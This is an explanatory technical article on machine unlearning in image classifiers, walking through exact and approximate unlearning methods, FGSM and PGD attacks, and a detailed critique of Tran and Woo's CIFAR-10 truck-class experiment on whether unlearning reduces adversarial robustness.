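# Adversarial robustness after machine unlearning in image classifiers

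## Unlearning, adversarial examples and how the two are measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving the right label when somebody has slightly altered the picture to fool it. The practical question is whether making a classifier forget some of its training pictures, through a weight adjustment that takes little compute, also makes it easier to fool. In *Fairness and Robustness in Machine Unlearning*, Tran and Woo (2025) found that it did when they made two networks forget the truck class, though other experiments only partly agree. Tran and Woo also proposed using robustness to score unlearning methods.

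The original model is the classifier trained on all the data. To remove some of that data, an operator divides it into a forget set to be removed and a retain set that can be kept. The retrained model is a network trained from scratch on only the retain set, while the unlearned model is the result of applying an unlearning method to the original model. The task is called class unlearning when the forget set is a whole class, such as every truck, and sample unlearning when it is a selection of individual images.

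### Why operators delete data, and why retraining is the standard

The best-known reason for unlearning is privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let individuals ask for their personal data to be erased. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that a model may have memorised parts of its training data, so deleting a record from the database is not enough. Face recognition is the obvious case for class unlearning because each class is one person.

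Other reasons for unlearning have little to do with privacy. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) mention removing outdated examples, poisoned samples, wrong labels and data that carries harmful biases, and they argue that the purpose determines what counts as success. An operator removing a bias wants the model to mislabel the forget set as often as possible, but one honouring a privacy request wants an error rate only as high as that of a model that never saw the images, because unusually high error on a person's photographs could reveal that they had been deleted.

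An image's influence is hard to remove from a trained model's weights. Training updates the weights in small steps on randomly drawn batches, and each step starts from weights shaped by all the earlier ones, so the influence of one image spreads through every later update. Retraining from scratch on the retain set is sure to remove that influence. The forget set cannot affect the retrained model, so researchers use that model as the standard of comparison.

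Two training runs on the same data end with different weights, so Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning in terms of distributions of models. Training on a point and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution as never training on it. Methods that meet this definition are called exact.

The same team developed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning if the operator sets it up before the original training. SISA splits the training data into disjoint shards and trains a separate network on each. Within a shard, the operator adds the data to training one slice at a time and saves the weights before each new slice. The networks classify an image by vote. To delete an image from the training data, the operator finds the shard that holds it, reloads the weights saved just before its slice was added, and resumes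 training that network without the image. The other networks were not trained on the image, so they do not need to change.

Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each. They handled 8 deletion requests on a data set of purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, the speed-up was only 1.36 times, and top-5 accuracy (the right label among the five highest scores) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained network recovered most of that loss. With more shards, each deletion takes less computation, but each network has less training data.

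Approximate unlearning is faster but gives up the guarantee of exact unlearning. The operator briefly adjusts the original model's weights to approximate the result of retraining. Most research is on approximate methods. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) counted 9 papers on exact unlearning, 98 on approximate methods without a formal guarantee, and 25 on approximate methods with one.

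### The (ε, δ) condition

Those formal guarantees rest on a definition borrowed from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Write A for the training procedure, D for the full training data, D_f for the forget set, D_r for the retain set and U for the unlearning method. Both retraining and unlearning involve chance, so each gives a probability distribution over possible models. The method U satisfies the condition if, for every set S of possible models,

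Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D_r) ∈ S] + δ

and

Pr[A(D_r) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ S] + δ.

In words: whatever property of the final model one cares to name, unlearning and retraining must produce it with nearly the same probability. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and suppose that 20% of retraining runs give a model with some property. Unlearning must then give it in between about 17% and 23% of runs. With both numbers at zero the distributions are identical and unlearning is exact. (This ε has nothing to do with the ε that measures the size of an attack on an image, although the literature uses the same letter for both.)

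The condition goes back to *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), and its details vary between papers. In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) distinguish a strict version, which covers everything the algorithm stores, from a weaker one, which covers only the output an observer can see. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) refers to closeness to a "suitable retraining procedure". *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) allows the reference to be any certifying algorithm without access to the forget set, with retraining from scratch as the (0, 0) case.

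A successfully unlearned model can still classify the forget set correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) explains that if the retrained model labels a deleted image correctly, the unlearned model should too. The retrained model usually does so in sample unlearning, because it was trained on many similar images. In class unlearning, a model retrained without the truck class has no truck label, so its accuracy on trucks is zero.

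The condition also applies to robustness, because S may be any set of models, including all those that a given attack fools more than half the time. A method that met the condition with small ε and δ would therefore produce such models about as often as retraining does. None of the six methods that recur in the robustness experiments comes with this guarantee, so whether they do the same is unknown until someone measures it.

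Kurmanji and colleagues report two objections from earlier work to using retraining as the standard for judging unlearning. First, training on two data sets with no images in common can yield arbitrarily similar weights, so matching the weights of a retrained model does not prove that the data has been unlearned. Second, retraining with different settings, such as another learning rate, gives a different distribution of models, so a method may score poorly because it does not match one particular retrained model. The second objection also applies to robustness, which depends on training settings too, so a fair comparison needs a retrained model with the same settings as the original.

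### Six approximate methods

All six methods start from the original weights and take small gradient steps. They differ in which images they use and in what they do to the loss. The loss is a number that is large when the model gives the right label a low probability, and training lowers it.

In fine-tuning, the operator continues training the model on only the retain set and relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose accuracy on data that is no longer used in training. In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) use a large learning rate to speed up the forgetting. Tran and Woo call the same method catastrophic forgetting.

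Gradient ascent uses only the forget set and reverses normal training by changing the weights at each step to increase the loss on the forget images. Nothing in the procedure preserves accuracy on other images. The thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) groups gradient ascent with methods that need a small learning rate and early stopping to maintain the model's general accuracy.

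Random relabelling minimises the loss as in ordinary training, but gives each forget image a random wrong label. Chen and colleagues fine-tune on the relabelled forget set alone, whereas Tran and Woo train on the forget and retain sets and draw new random labels at every iteration. Two papers that report results for "random labels" may therefore have tested rather different procedures.

Boundary Shrink, which Chen and colleagues devised for class unlearning, replaces the random label with a carefully chosen one. They had noticed that a retrained model scatters the images of the missing class among the other classes according to resemblance. For each forget image x with label y, the method proceeds as follows:

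1. Compute x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the original model's loss with respect to the pixels. This moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Run the original model on x′ and note the label it gives, which Chen and colleagues call the nearest but incorrect label.
3. Attach that label to the unaltered image x.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the relabelled forget images.

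The classifier then assigns the forgotten class's former region to the neighbouring classes. The procedure uses only the forget set, which helps when the operator no longer has the rest of the data or is not allowed to use it.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt how well unlearning can work using only the trained model and the forget set. It constructs several data sets that lead to practically the same trained model but to clearly different retrained models once the same forget set is removed. A forget-only method cannot distinguish these cases, so its output cannot be close to every retrained model. Such methods therefore cannot in general combine a small ε with useful accuracy. This worst-case result does not predict how gradient ascent or Boundary Shrink will perform on a given set of photographs, but neither method can be assumed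 to come close to retraining.

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is essentially random relabelling with some of the weights held fixed. It first computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set with respect to each weight of the original model. Weights whose gradient is at or above a threshold in absolute value are salient and may change; the rest keep their original values. With the threshold at the median, about half the weights may change. The method then trains the salient weights on both sets, using the sum of two losses: one on the forget images with random wrong labels, and one, multiplied by a constant α, on the retain images with their true labels.

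SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, also uses both sets. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, and trains a second copy, the student. For an image x, let d(x) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities of the teacher and those of the student, a measure that is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. SCRUB minimises

α · (mean of d over the retain set) + γ · (mean loss on the retain set) − (mean of d over the forget set).

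The minus sign pushes the student away from the teacher on the forget images, while the other two terms preserve its behavior on the other images. Optimizing all three terms at once made the loss oscillate, so the method alternates between a pass over the forget set to increase the divergence and a pass over the retain set to repair the damage. It ends with a few extra repair passes. For privacy requests, the method adds a step called rewinding. The operator saves the weights after every pass and measures the final student's error on held-out images that resemble the forget set. This approximates the error that a model trained without the forget set would have on it, so the operator restores the saved weights whose error on the forget set is closest to that value.

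### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong label, although a person looking at it would see no reason to change the answer. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, makes one in a single step:

x′ = x + η · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Here f is the classifier, y the true label and L the loss. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by η in that direction. η is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make to any pixel. Boundary Shrink uses the same formula to pick its labels, but with a larger budget, because the change doesn't have to go unnoticed.

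Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from the image or a random point near it, takes a small step of size α along the sign of the gradient, then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. After each step, it returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. With 20 or 50 steps, the attack can follow a curved loss surface that a single step would approximate poorly. Some papers limit the overall length of the change (the ℓ2 norm) instead of the change per pixel, and budgets in the two measures are not comparable.

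On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each colour channel, so the attack may change each value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Ordinary networks have almost no accuracy left under PGD at this budget, so two of them will look equally bad even if one fails at a much lower budget than the other. Experiments on ordinary networks therefore need smaller budgets to show a difference.

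Networks that withstand perturbations of 8/255 to some degree have usually been adversarially trained. At each training step, the developer runs an attack, typically PGD, on the current batch and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The aim is to find weights that minimise the largest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. It also takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, so retraining such a model takes more computation too.

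Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the percentage it still labels correctly after an attack of stated type and size. The two can differ widely. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny trained ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that scored 94.8% on clean test images, 21.7% after 50 steps of PGD and 11.2% after another attack, CW.

Accuracy under a given attack is an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, because a better attack within the same budget may succeed on images where this one fails. FGSM often fails where a better attack would succeed because it assumes that the loss rises linearly over the whole step. Where the loss doesn't, the step may overshoot a nearby region that the model misclassifies, or end where the loss is no higher than before. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, whose unlearning method needs adversarial examples very close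 to the forget images, found that FGSM missed the close ones. In extreme cases, a network trained on FGSM images has high accuracy against FGSM but close to zero against PGD.

A difference between unlearned and retrained models under FGSM alone is hard to interpret. Unlearning can alter both the shape of the loss surface and the position of the decision boundary, and the difference might reflect either.

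### A loss that clean accuracy does not show

A classifier with two inputs and two classes shows how robustness can fall while clean accuracy stays the same. It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. Suppose the retrained model has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. It correctly classifies the point x = (0.6, 0.3), whose true class is positive, because the score is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4.

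To lower the score, FGSM subtracts η from the first input, whose weight is positive, and adds η to the second, whose weight is negative. The score becomes 0.4 − 2η − η = 0.4 − 3η, so the label flips once η exceeds 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133.

Now suppose the unlearned model has w = (8, −6) and b = −2.8. The same point scores 4.8 − 1.8 − 2.8 = 0.2, which is still positive, so the label is correct. But the attack now lowers the score by 14η, so any η above 0.2/14 ≈ 0.014 changes the label. At a budget of 0.1, the altered point is (0.5, 0.4). The retrained model gives it a score of 0.1 and keeps the correct label, while the unlearned model gives it −1.2 and mislabels it.

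What counts is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is how far each input must move to reach the decision boundary. Clean accuracy records only the side of the boundary on which a point lies. Two models can agree on every test image and still differ almost tenfold in the perturbation they withstand, as here. (For a linear classifier FGSM is the best possible attack within its budget, because the gradient is the same everywhere. The doubts about single steps arise only with curved loss surfaces.)

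### The usual scores

Papers on unlearning usually report five numbers: accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and test images, the result of a membership inference attack, and run time. A membership inference attack uses a model's output to guess whether a given image was in the training data, typically by exploiting models' higher confidence on images they were trained on. Fan and colleagues report all five for a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, after unlearning a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They use the attack score to mean the share of forget images that the attack classifies as not in the training data.

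| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Attack score (%) | Run time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.76 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 43.29 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.37 | 99.88 | 94.06 | 2.70 | 2.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.31 | 99.50 | 94.01 | 1.70 | 0.13 |
| Random relabelling | 92.39 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 37.36 | 2.64 |
| Boundary Shrink | 98.22 | 98.29 | 92.69 | 8.96 | 0.43 |
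| SalUn | 97.15 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 14.39 | 2.66 |

The target in each column except the last is the retrained model's value. Gradient ascent comes within a quarter of a point of that value on test images, in a fraction of the time, but its forget-set accuracy and attack score suggest that it has hardly forgotten anything. Fan and colleagues therefore warn against judging a method by a single number. They average its four distances from retraining, which gives 1.15 points for SalUn and 4.12 for gradient ascent.

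The accuracies and the attack score in the table are all measured on unaltered images. A membership inference attack targets privacy, and it uses the model's output without changing the pixels. A method could therefore match retraining in all four columns even if its decision boundary were ten times closer to the test images than the retrained model's.

More elaborate evaluations also leave out adversarial accuracy. *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, has seven criteria that include the distance between the weights of the unlearned and retrained models and the agreement of their predictions, but not adversarial accuracy.

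Their results also show how much single runs can vary. When they removed random samples from a face data set, random relabelling on a ResNet-18 gave a forget accuracy 48.9 percentage points below that of retraining, with a standard deviation of 34.0 points over ten seeds (the starting numbers that fix the random choices in a run). The forget set held at most 18 images, which accounts for some of the spread. Even so, a robustness result from one original model and one unlearning run is less reliable than its reported precision suggests.

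### Three comparisons

Once an experimenter has attacked an unlearned model, the adversarial accuracy needs something to stand against, and the literature uses different references.

Comparing the unlearned model with the retrained model fits the definition of unlearning. The robustness gap is the retrained model's adversarial accuracy minus the unlearned model's under the same attack, so a positive gap means the unlearned model is less robust than retraining would have made it. Comparing the unlearned model with the original shows whether the classifier is more fragile than it was before unlearning. Comparing two unlearned models shows which method is better, but not whether either is good.

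Comparing an unlearned model with the original can give a different result from comparing it with the retrained model. Suppose that under one attack the original model scores 50%, the retrained model 44%, and two unlearned models 45% and 40%. The unlearned model at 45% has lost five points against the original but is slightly more robust than the retrained model. The one at 40% has a robustness gap of four points against the retrained model. Reporting only the fall from 50% would attribute to both unlearning methods a loss that comes largely from having less data.

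Class unlearning complicates measurement because it changes the task. A model choosing among nine classes instead of ten has one fewer wrong answer available, which may make it look more robust than the original for reasons unrelated to its weights. If the attacked images still include the forgotten class, even a perfectly retrained CIFAR-10 model cannot score above 90%, because it gets every image of that class wrong. In their truck-class experiment, Tran and Woo report adversarial accuracies for the retrained model and five unlearned ones but not for the original, so readers can compare the unlearned models with the retrained one and with each other, but cannot tell how robust the original was.

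## Forgetting the truck class with five methods

Tran and Woo published their truck experiment in 2025, in a five-page paper for the ACM Web Conference. They describe it as the first work to focus on fairness and robustness in unlearning algorithms. The claim is too strong for robustness, because *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* had shown in 2024 that maliciously chosen deletion requests can make a model easier to fool. Tran and Woo removed a single class without malicious intent, using five ordinary methods, and compared each result with a retrained model.

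### Networks and settings

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, divided equally among ten classes, so forgetting trucks means removing 5,000 training images and keeping 45,000. Tran and Woo did this with a ResNet50, a deeper relative of the ResNet-18, and a small vision transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts a picture into patches and computes how they relate to one another, while a convolutional network such as a ResNet slides small filters across the picture.

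They trained the ResNet50 from scratch for 400 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the ViT for 1,500. Both runs used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, with a fixed learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 128 images. For each network they trained an original and a retrained model, and then applied each unlearning method to the original for 50 epochs:

- Fine-tuning kept the settings of the original training.
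- Random relabelling also kept those settings.
- SCRUB used Adam, again with a learning rate of 0.0001.
- SalUn used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a learning rate of 0.0001, with a weight decay of 0.0005, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and a momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each step over into the next.
- Boundary Shrink used SGD at 0.0001, and an FGSM step of 0.1 to find the substitute labels.

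They did not test gradient ascent.

Fifty epochs on the retain set take about an eighth of the computation needed to retrain the ResNet50, and about a thirtieth of that needed to retrain the ViT. Boundary Shrink takes far less computation because each of its epochs covers only 5,000 images. It processes 250,000 images in total, compared with 18 million for retraining the ResNet50.

### Clean accuracy and forgetting

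The next table gives accuracy on unaltered test images, separately for the nine kept classes and for trucks.

| Method | ResNet50, kept classes (%) | ResNet50, trucks (%) | ViT, kept classes (%) | ViT, trucks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 92 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Boundary Shrink | 92 | 18 | 72 | 15 |
| Fine-tuning | 88 | 0 | 73 | 1 |
| Random relabelling | 78 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| SCRUB | 88 | 0 | 75 | 22 |
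| SalUn | 82 | 1 | 69 | 0 |

Three of the ten models had clearly not fully unlearned the truck class. After Boundary Shrink, the ResNet50 still classified about 18% of the 1,000 test trucks correctly, and the ViT about 15%. SCRUB removed the class completely from the ResNet50, but the ViT still classified 22% of the test trucks and 38% of the training trucks correctly.

Other methods forgot the trucks but lowered accuracy on the remaining classes. Random relabelling gave a ResNet50 with 99% accuracy on the kept training images but only 78% on the kept test images, 14 points below retraining. SalUn's ResNet50 was 10 points below retraining. This is surprising because Fan and colleagues, who devised SalUn, came within half a point of retraining on test images when they removed random CIFAR-10 samples from a ResNet-18. Their task was different, but a gap this large suggests that the settings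 used here may not have suited SalUn.

The Boundary Shrink figures for the ResNet50 are also odd. Tran and Woo report 89% accuracy on the kept training images and 92% on the kept test images, although networks nearly always do better on the images they were trained on. They don't comment on this. It could be a misprint, but three points either way would not change the comparisons that follow.

### Accuracy under attack

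Tran and Woo attacked the test images with FGSM, using η = 0.001 for the ResNet50 and η = 0.01 for the ViT. The table below shows their adversarial accuracies. The "share kept" columns, which they did not report, divide adversarial accuracy by clean accuracy on the nine kept classes. This rough check partly adjusts for the fact that a model that labels fewer clean images correctly has fewer correct labels to lose.

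| Method | ResNet50 under attack (%) | ResNet50, share kept (%) | ViT under attack (%) | ViT, share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 52 | 57 | 63 | 84 |
| Boundary Shrink | 45 | 49 | 58 | 81 |
| Fine-tuning | 25 | 28 | 60 | 82 |
| Random relabelling | 22 | 28 | 58 | 79 |
| SCRUB | 19 | 22 | 62 | 83 |
| SalUn | 12 | 15 | 56 | 81 |

On the ResNet50, Boundary Shrink has a robustness gap of 7 points, and the other four methods have gaps of 27 to 40 points. Lower clean accuracy cannot account for most of these gaps. The retrained model keeps 57% of its clean accuracy under the attack, while SalUn's model keeps 15%.

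Subtraction gives a more exact breakdown. Write c for a model's clean accuracy and a for its adversarial accuracy, with subscript R for the retrained model and U for the unlearned one. The attack costs each model c − a points, and the robustness gap splits into two parts:

a_R − a_U = (c_R − c_U) + [(c_U − a_U) − (c_R − a_R)].

The first part is the difference in clean accuracy, and the second is the extra damage that the attack does to the unlearned model. For SalUn on the ResNet50, the 40 points divide into 10 of clean accuracy and 30 of extra damage. SCRUB's 33 points divide into 4 and 29, and fine-tuning's 27 into 4 and 23. Random relabelling has the largest difference in clean accuracy, 14 of its 30 points. Its adversarial accuracy is lower than fine-tuning's, but the attack lowers its accuracy by fewer points (56 against 63), and both methods keep the same share of their clean accuracy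 under attack.

The ViT results are much milder. The attack lowers the retrained ViT's accuracy by 12 points and that of the unlearned ViTs by 13 to 15. SalUn again has the largest gap, at 7 points, but 6 of those come from lower clean accuracy. The five methods' gaps total 21 points, of which 13 come from lower clean accuracy and 8 from extra damage. Extra damage exceeds the loss of clean accuracy only for random relabelling (3 points against 2) and SCRUB (1 point against none). The figures are rounded to whole percentages, so differences this small are weak evidence.

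The ResNet50 results support Tran and Woo's claim that approximate unlearning leaves a classifier much easier to fool than retraining does, but the ViT results barely support it. The methods also rank differently on the two models. SCRUB is second from the bottom on the ResNet50 and the best approximate method on the ViT. SalUn has the lowest adversarial accuracy on both, but its share kept on the ViT is unremarkable.

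### Robust models that still recognised trucks

On each network, the approximate method with the highest adversarial accuracy also forgot the least. The ResNet50 unlearned with Boundary Shrink still recognised 18% of test trucks, and the ViT unlearned with SCRUB recognised 22%. These methods may have changed the original model less, preserving both its robustness and some of its ability to recognise trucks. If so, part of their advantage in adversarial accuracy comes from incomplete forgetting.

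The pattern does not always hold. Boundary Shrink's ViT also forgot incompletely, at 15%, but its adversarial accuracy of 58% was no better than that of random relabelling, which forgot everything. The optimiser does not separate robust models from fragile ones either. Boundary Shrink and SalUn both used SGD with a learning rate of 0.0001, yet Boundary Shrink did well on the ResNet50, while SalUn's ResNet50 was the most fragile of all. SGD usually moves weights much less than Adam does at the same rate, though SalUn also used momentum, which makes the steps larger.

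Tran and Woo ran every method for 50 epochs, so their ranking reflects both how thoroughly each method had forgotten trucks and how much it had damaged the model in the process. A fairer comparison would run each method until it reached the same accuracy on trucks, then attack the resulting models.

### The size of the attack

Tran and Woo do not state how they scaled the pixel values, which determines how large a change η represents. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, as is common, η = 0.001 changes each colour value by about a quarter of one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, and the η = 0.01 used for the ViT changes it by about two and a half steps. Scaling from −1 to 1, also common, would halve both figures.

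An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so saving the attacked picture would round away a quarter-step change and return every pixel to its original value. *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (2021) reports the same problem with another attack, CW, whose perturbations on CIFAR-10 were often so small that rounding essentially undid them. An attacker could use η = 0.001 only by feeding unrounded numbers directly into the network. The ResNet50 result is therefore better read as a measurement of how close the test images lie to the decision boundary than as a realistic attack.

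On that reading, the result is alarming for all the ResNet50s, including the retrained one, which lost more than two fifths of its correct labels when pixels changed by a quarter step. The network in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, an 18-layer ResNet variant with 92.76% clean accuracy, kept 17.2% of its correct labels under FGSM at three steps per pixel. SalUn's ResNet50 kept about the same share under a change one twelfth that size. The networks and training differ, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

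A single-step attack can make the same network look more robust than it is. When its developers replaced FGSM with ten small steps within the same budget, the share of correct labels that survived fell from 17.2% to 0.5%. *Mitigating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks in Very Deep Networks* (2020) reports a similar gap for an undefended ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy at a budget of 0.03 was 21.4% under FGSM and 0.01% under ten-step PGD.

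This is a more serious problem for the ViT results than for the ResNet50 ones. Over a very short distance the loss is usually close to linear, so FGSM is nearly the best attack available. At η = 0.001, a stronger attack may not have lowered accuracy much further. But η = 0.01 is close to the three-step budget at which the ten-step attack did so much better, so a stronger attack could reduce the ViT's accuracy well below the reported figures.

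The budgets also make it hard to say that unlearning harms the ViT less. The size of a robustness gap depends on the budget, since an attack that reaches few decision boundaries cannot reveal much difference between models. In the two-input example of the linear classifiers, the unlearned model's label flipped at η ≈ 0.014 and the retrained model's at η ≈ 0.133, so a test at η = 0.01 would have found them equally robust. Tran and Woo's attack lowered the retrained ResNet50's accuracy by 40 points and the retrained ViT's by only 12, so a stronger attack on the ViTs might have produced larger gaps. The figures do suggest that the ViT withstands FGSM better than the ResNet50 in general, because it kept more of its accuracy under a budget ten times as large. Testing each network at several budgets would have made the two sets of gaps comparable.

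### The original model and the fine-tuning result

Fine-tuning's 25% on the ResNet50 is the most puzzling result in the experiment. Tran and Woo kept the original training settings, so the network had in effect received 450 epochs of ordinary training, the last 50 without truck images. Nothing in this procedure looks likely to harm robustness, yet the model scored less than half of the retrained model's 52%. Tran and Woo also call the result surprising, because the network's fairness-gap, their measure of how unequally a layer's features vary across classes, was close to that of the retrained model.

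The original model may also have scored about 25%. In that case fine-tuning did no harm, and the experiment would mainly show that this retrained network happened to be more robust than the original. Or the original may have scored about 50%, and the last 50 epochs halved its robustness. Tran and Woo don't report the original model's adversarial accuracy, so we can't tell which happened. They don't report its clean accuracy either.

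The Boundary Shrink result somewhat supports the second possibility. That method started from the same original ResNet50 and ended at 45% adversarial accuracy, and a procedure for removing trucks seems unlikely to have raised it from 25%. But this is an inference from a single model. It also doesn't justify the general statement that the approximate methods "make models more vulnerable to adversarial noise", because that describes a change from the original model, while Tran and Woo measured the difference from the retrained one.

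Repeated runs would help with the same puzzle. Tran and Woo give one number per method and no spread, so we can't tell how much two retrained ResNet50s, started from different random weights, would differ under this attack. Testing on 10,000 images adds an uncertainty of only about one point either way to an accuracy near 60%, which is enough to cast doubt on SCRUB's one-point gap on the ViT but too little to matter for gaps of 27 points or more. The differences between training runs could be much larger, particularly because the learning rate never falls, which leaves the weights still changing at the end of training.

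### Whether the attacked images included trucks

Tran and Woo write that they attacked "the Cifar-10 test set" but do not say whether they left the trucks out. Robustness researchers normally attack all 10,000 images, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports its CIFAR-10 results that way. But including the trucks here would favor models that had not fully forgotten them, because those models could still classify some trucks correctly.

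If trucks were counted, the retrained ResNet50 could label at most 83% of the unaltered test set correctly (92% of the nine tenths of images that aren't trucks), and the share of that accuracy it keeps under attack would rise from 57% to about 63%. SalUn's share would rise from 15% to 16%. The order of the methods on the ResNet50 would barely change. Trucks could account for at most 1.8 of Boundary Shrink's 45 points, so it would still be far ahead of the other approximate methods.

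The question matters more on the ViT, where SCRUB ranks first among the approximate methods, 2 points ahead of fine-tuning in adversarial accuracy. SCRUB's model recognised 22% of unaltered test trucks. Trucks make up a tenth of the test set, so they could have contributed up to 2.2 points to its adversarial accuracy. Its entire lead may therefore come from recognising trucks that it should have forgotten.

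The choice of class could matter as well. CIFAR-10 also contains automobiles, which resemble trucks more than most other classes do. A model retrained without trucks doesn't have to learn to tell the two apart, which is probably one of the harder distinctions in the data set, while the approximate methods start from a network that has already learned it. Forgetting frogs or ships might give different gaps. Tran and Woo tested only trucks in CIFAR-10, and they name larger data sets such as CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet as the next step.

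### Later work

No one appears to have replicated the experiment. Sungkyunkwan University's publication record for Tran and Woo's paper lists one citation in Scopus and one in Web of Science. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (Qiao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites the paper among works on the fairness and robustness of unlearning methods but does not test its result. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) also compares class-unlearned CIFAR-10 networks with retrained ones, using methods that include random relabelling and SalUn, but does not repeat the truck experiment.

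The most informative follow-up is *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026), by the same two researchers. They again removed classes from a ResNet50 and a ViT trained on CIFAR-10. This time they trained the ResNet50 with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, ran the unlearning methods for up to 100 epochs, and raised SalUn's learning rate a hundredfold to 0.01.

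A table in the supplement to *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* gives the accuracies after forgetting three of the ten classes. On test images of the kept classes, the retrained ResNet50 scored 94.2%, fine-tuning 94.6%, random relabelling 94.5%, SCRUB 94.7% and SalUn 93.3%. (Two of the table's column headings seem to be swapped. This column must refer to the kept classes, because a retrained model cannot score 94% on classes absent from its training data.) Random relabelling no longer has its 14-point deficit, and SalUn's has shrunk from 10 points to about one. SalUn still does badly on the ViT, with 73.2% against 85.5% for retraining.

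Some of this improvement may come from the easier task, since Tran and Woo found that the unlearned models came closer to retrained ones as more classes were removed. But the change is large enough to suggest that the settings caused much of the poor clean accuracy of the 2025 ResNet50s. The low adversarial accuracies might have the same cause. A badly tuned run can end with weights that classify unaltered test images poorly, and those weights may well leave the images they still classify correctly close to a decision boundary. Running FGSM on the 2026 networks would test this with little compute. Tran and Woo judged them by clean accuracy, membership inference and how slowly they relearned the forgotten classes, and left the effects of unlearning on fairness and security for future work.

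## Explanations of the lost robustness

Poorly chosen settings may explain some of the robustness that Tran and Woo's networks lost, but a full explanation must also identify what changed inside the networks. Tran and Woo attribute the loss to how widely a network spreads out the images of each class.

### The fairness-gap

Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Normalisation layers rescale these features to keep training stable. In a ResNet, batch normalisation subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. In a ViT, layer normalisation does the same across all the features of a single image.

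Tran and Woo measure the spread of each class after every normalisation layer. For class c and a layer l with d features, they define the variance as

σ_c^l = trace(Σ_c^l) / d,

where Σ_c^l is the covariance matrix of the features over the images of that class. The trace adds up the variances of the individual features, so σ_c^l is the average variance per feature. The fairness-gap of the layer is the largest class variance minus the smallest:

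fairness-gap at layer l = max_c σ_c^l − min_c σ_c^l.

Suppose a layer gives three classes variances of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.68. Its fairness-gap is 0.68 − 0.55 = 0.13, where "fairness" means only that the layer treats the classes alike. If unlearning changes the variances to 0.45, 0.60 and 0.95, the gap grows to 0.50.

Tran and Woo conjecture that a robust unlearning method should preserve the original model's fairness-gap on the retain set, and that a model with a larger fairness-gap is more vulnerable to attack. Normalisation fixes the total variance at 1, so they take a large gap to mean that some class has a high variance. They reason that high variance indicates overfitting, and that an overfitted model reacts strongly to small changes in its input.

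### Testing the conjectures

Tran and Woo computed the fairness-gaps on test images of the nine kept classes. Retraining, fine-tuning and Boundary Shrink produced ResNet50 models with gaps close to the original model's. Random relabelling caused small fluctuations in the middle and last layers, while SalUn and SCRUB caused large ones in the last layers. The three models with fluctuating gaps also had the lowest adversarial accuracies.

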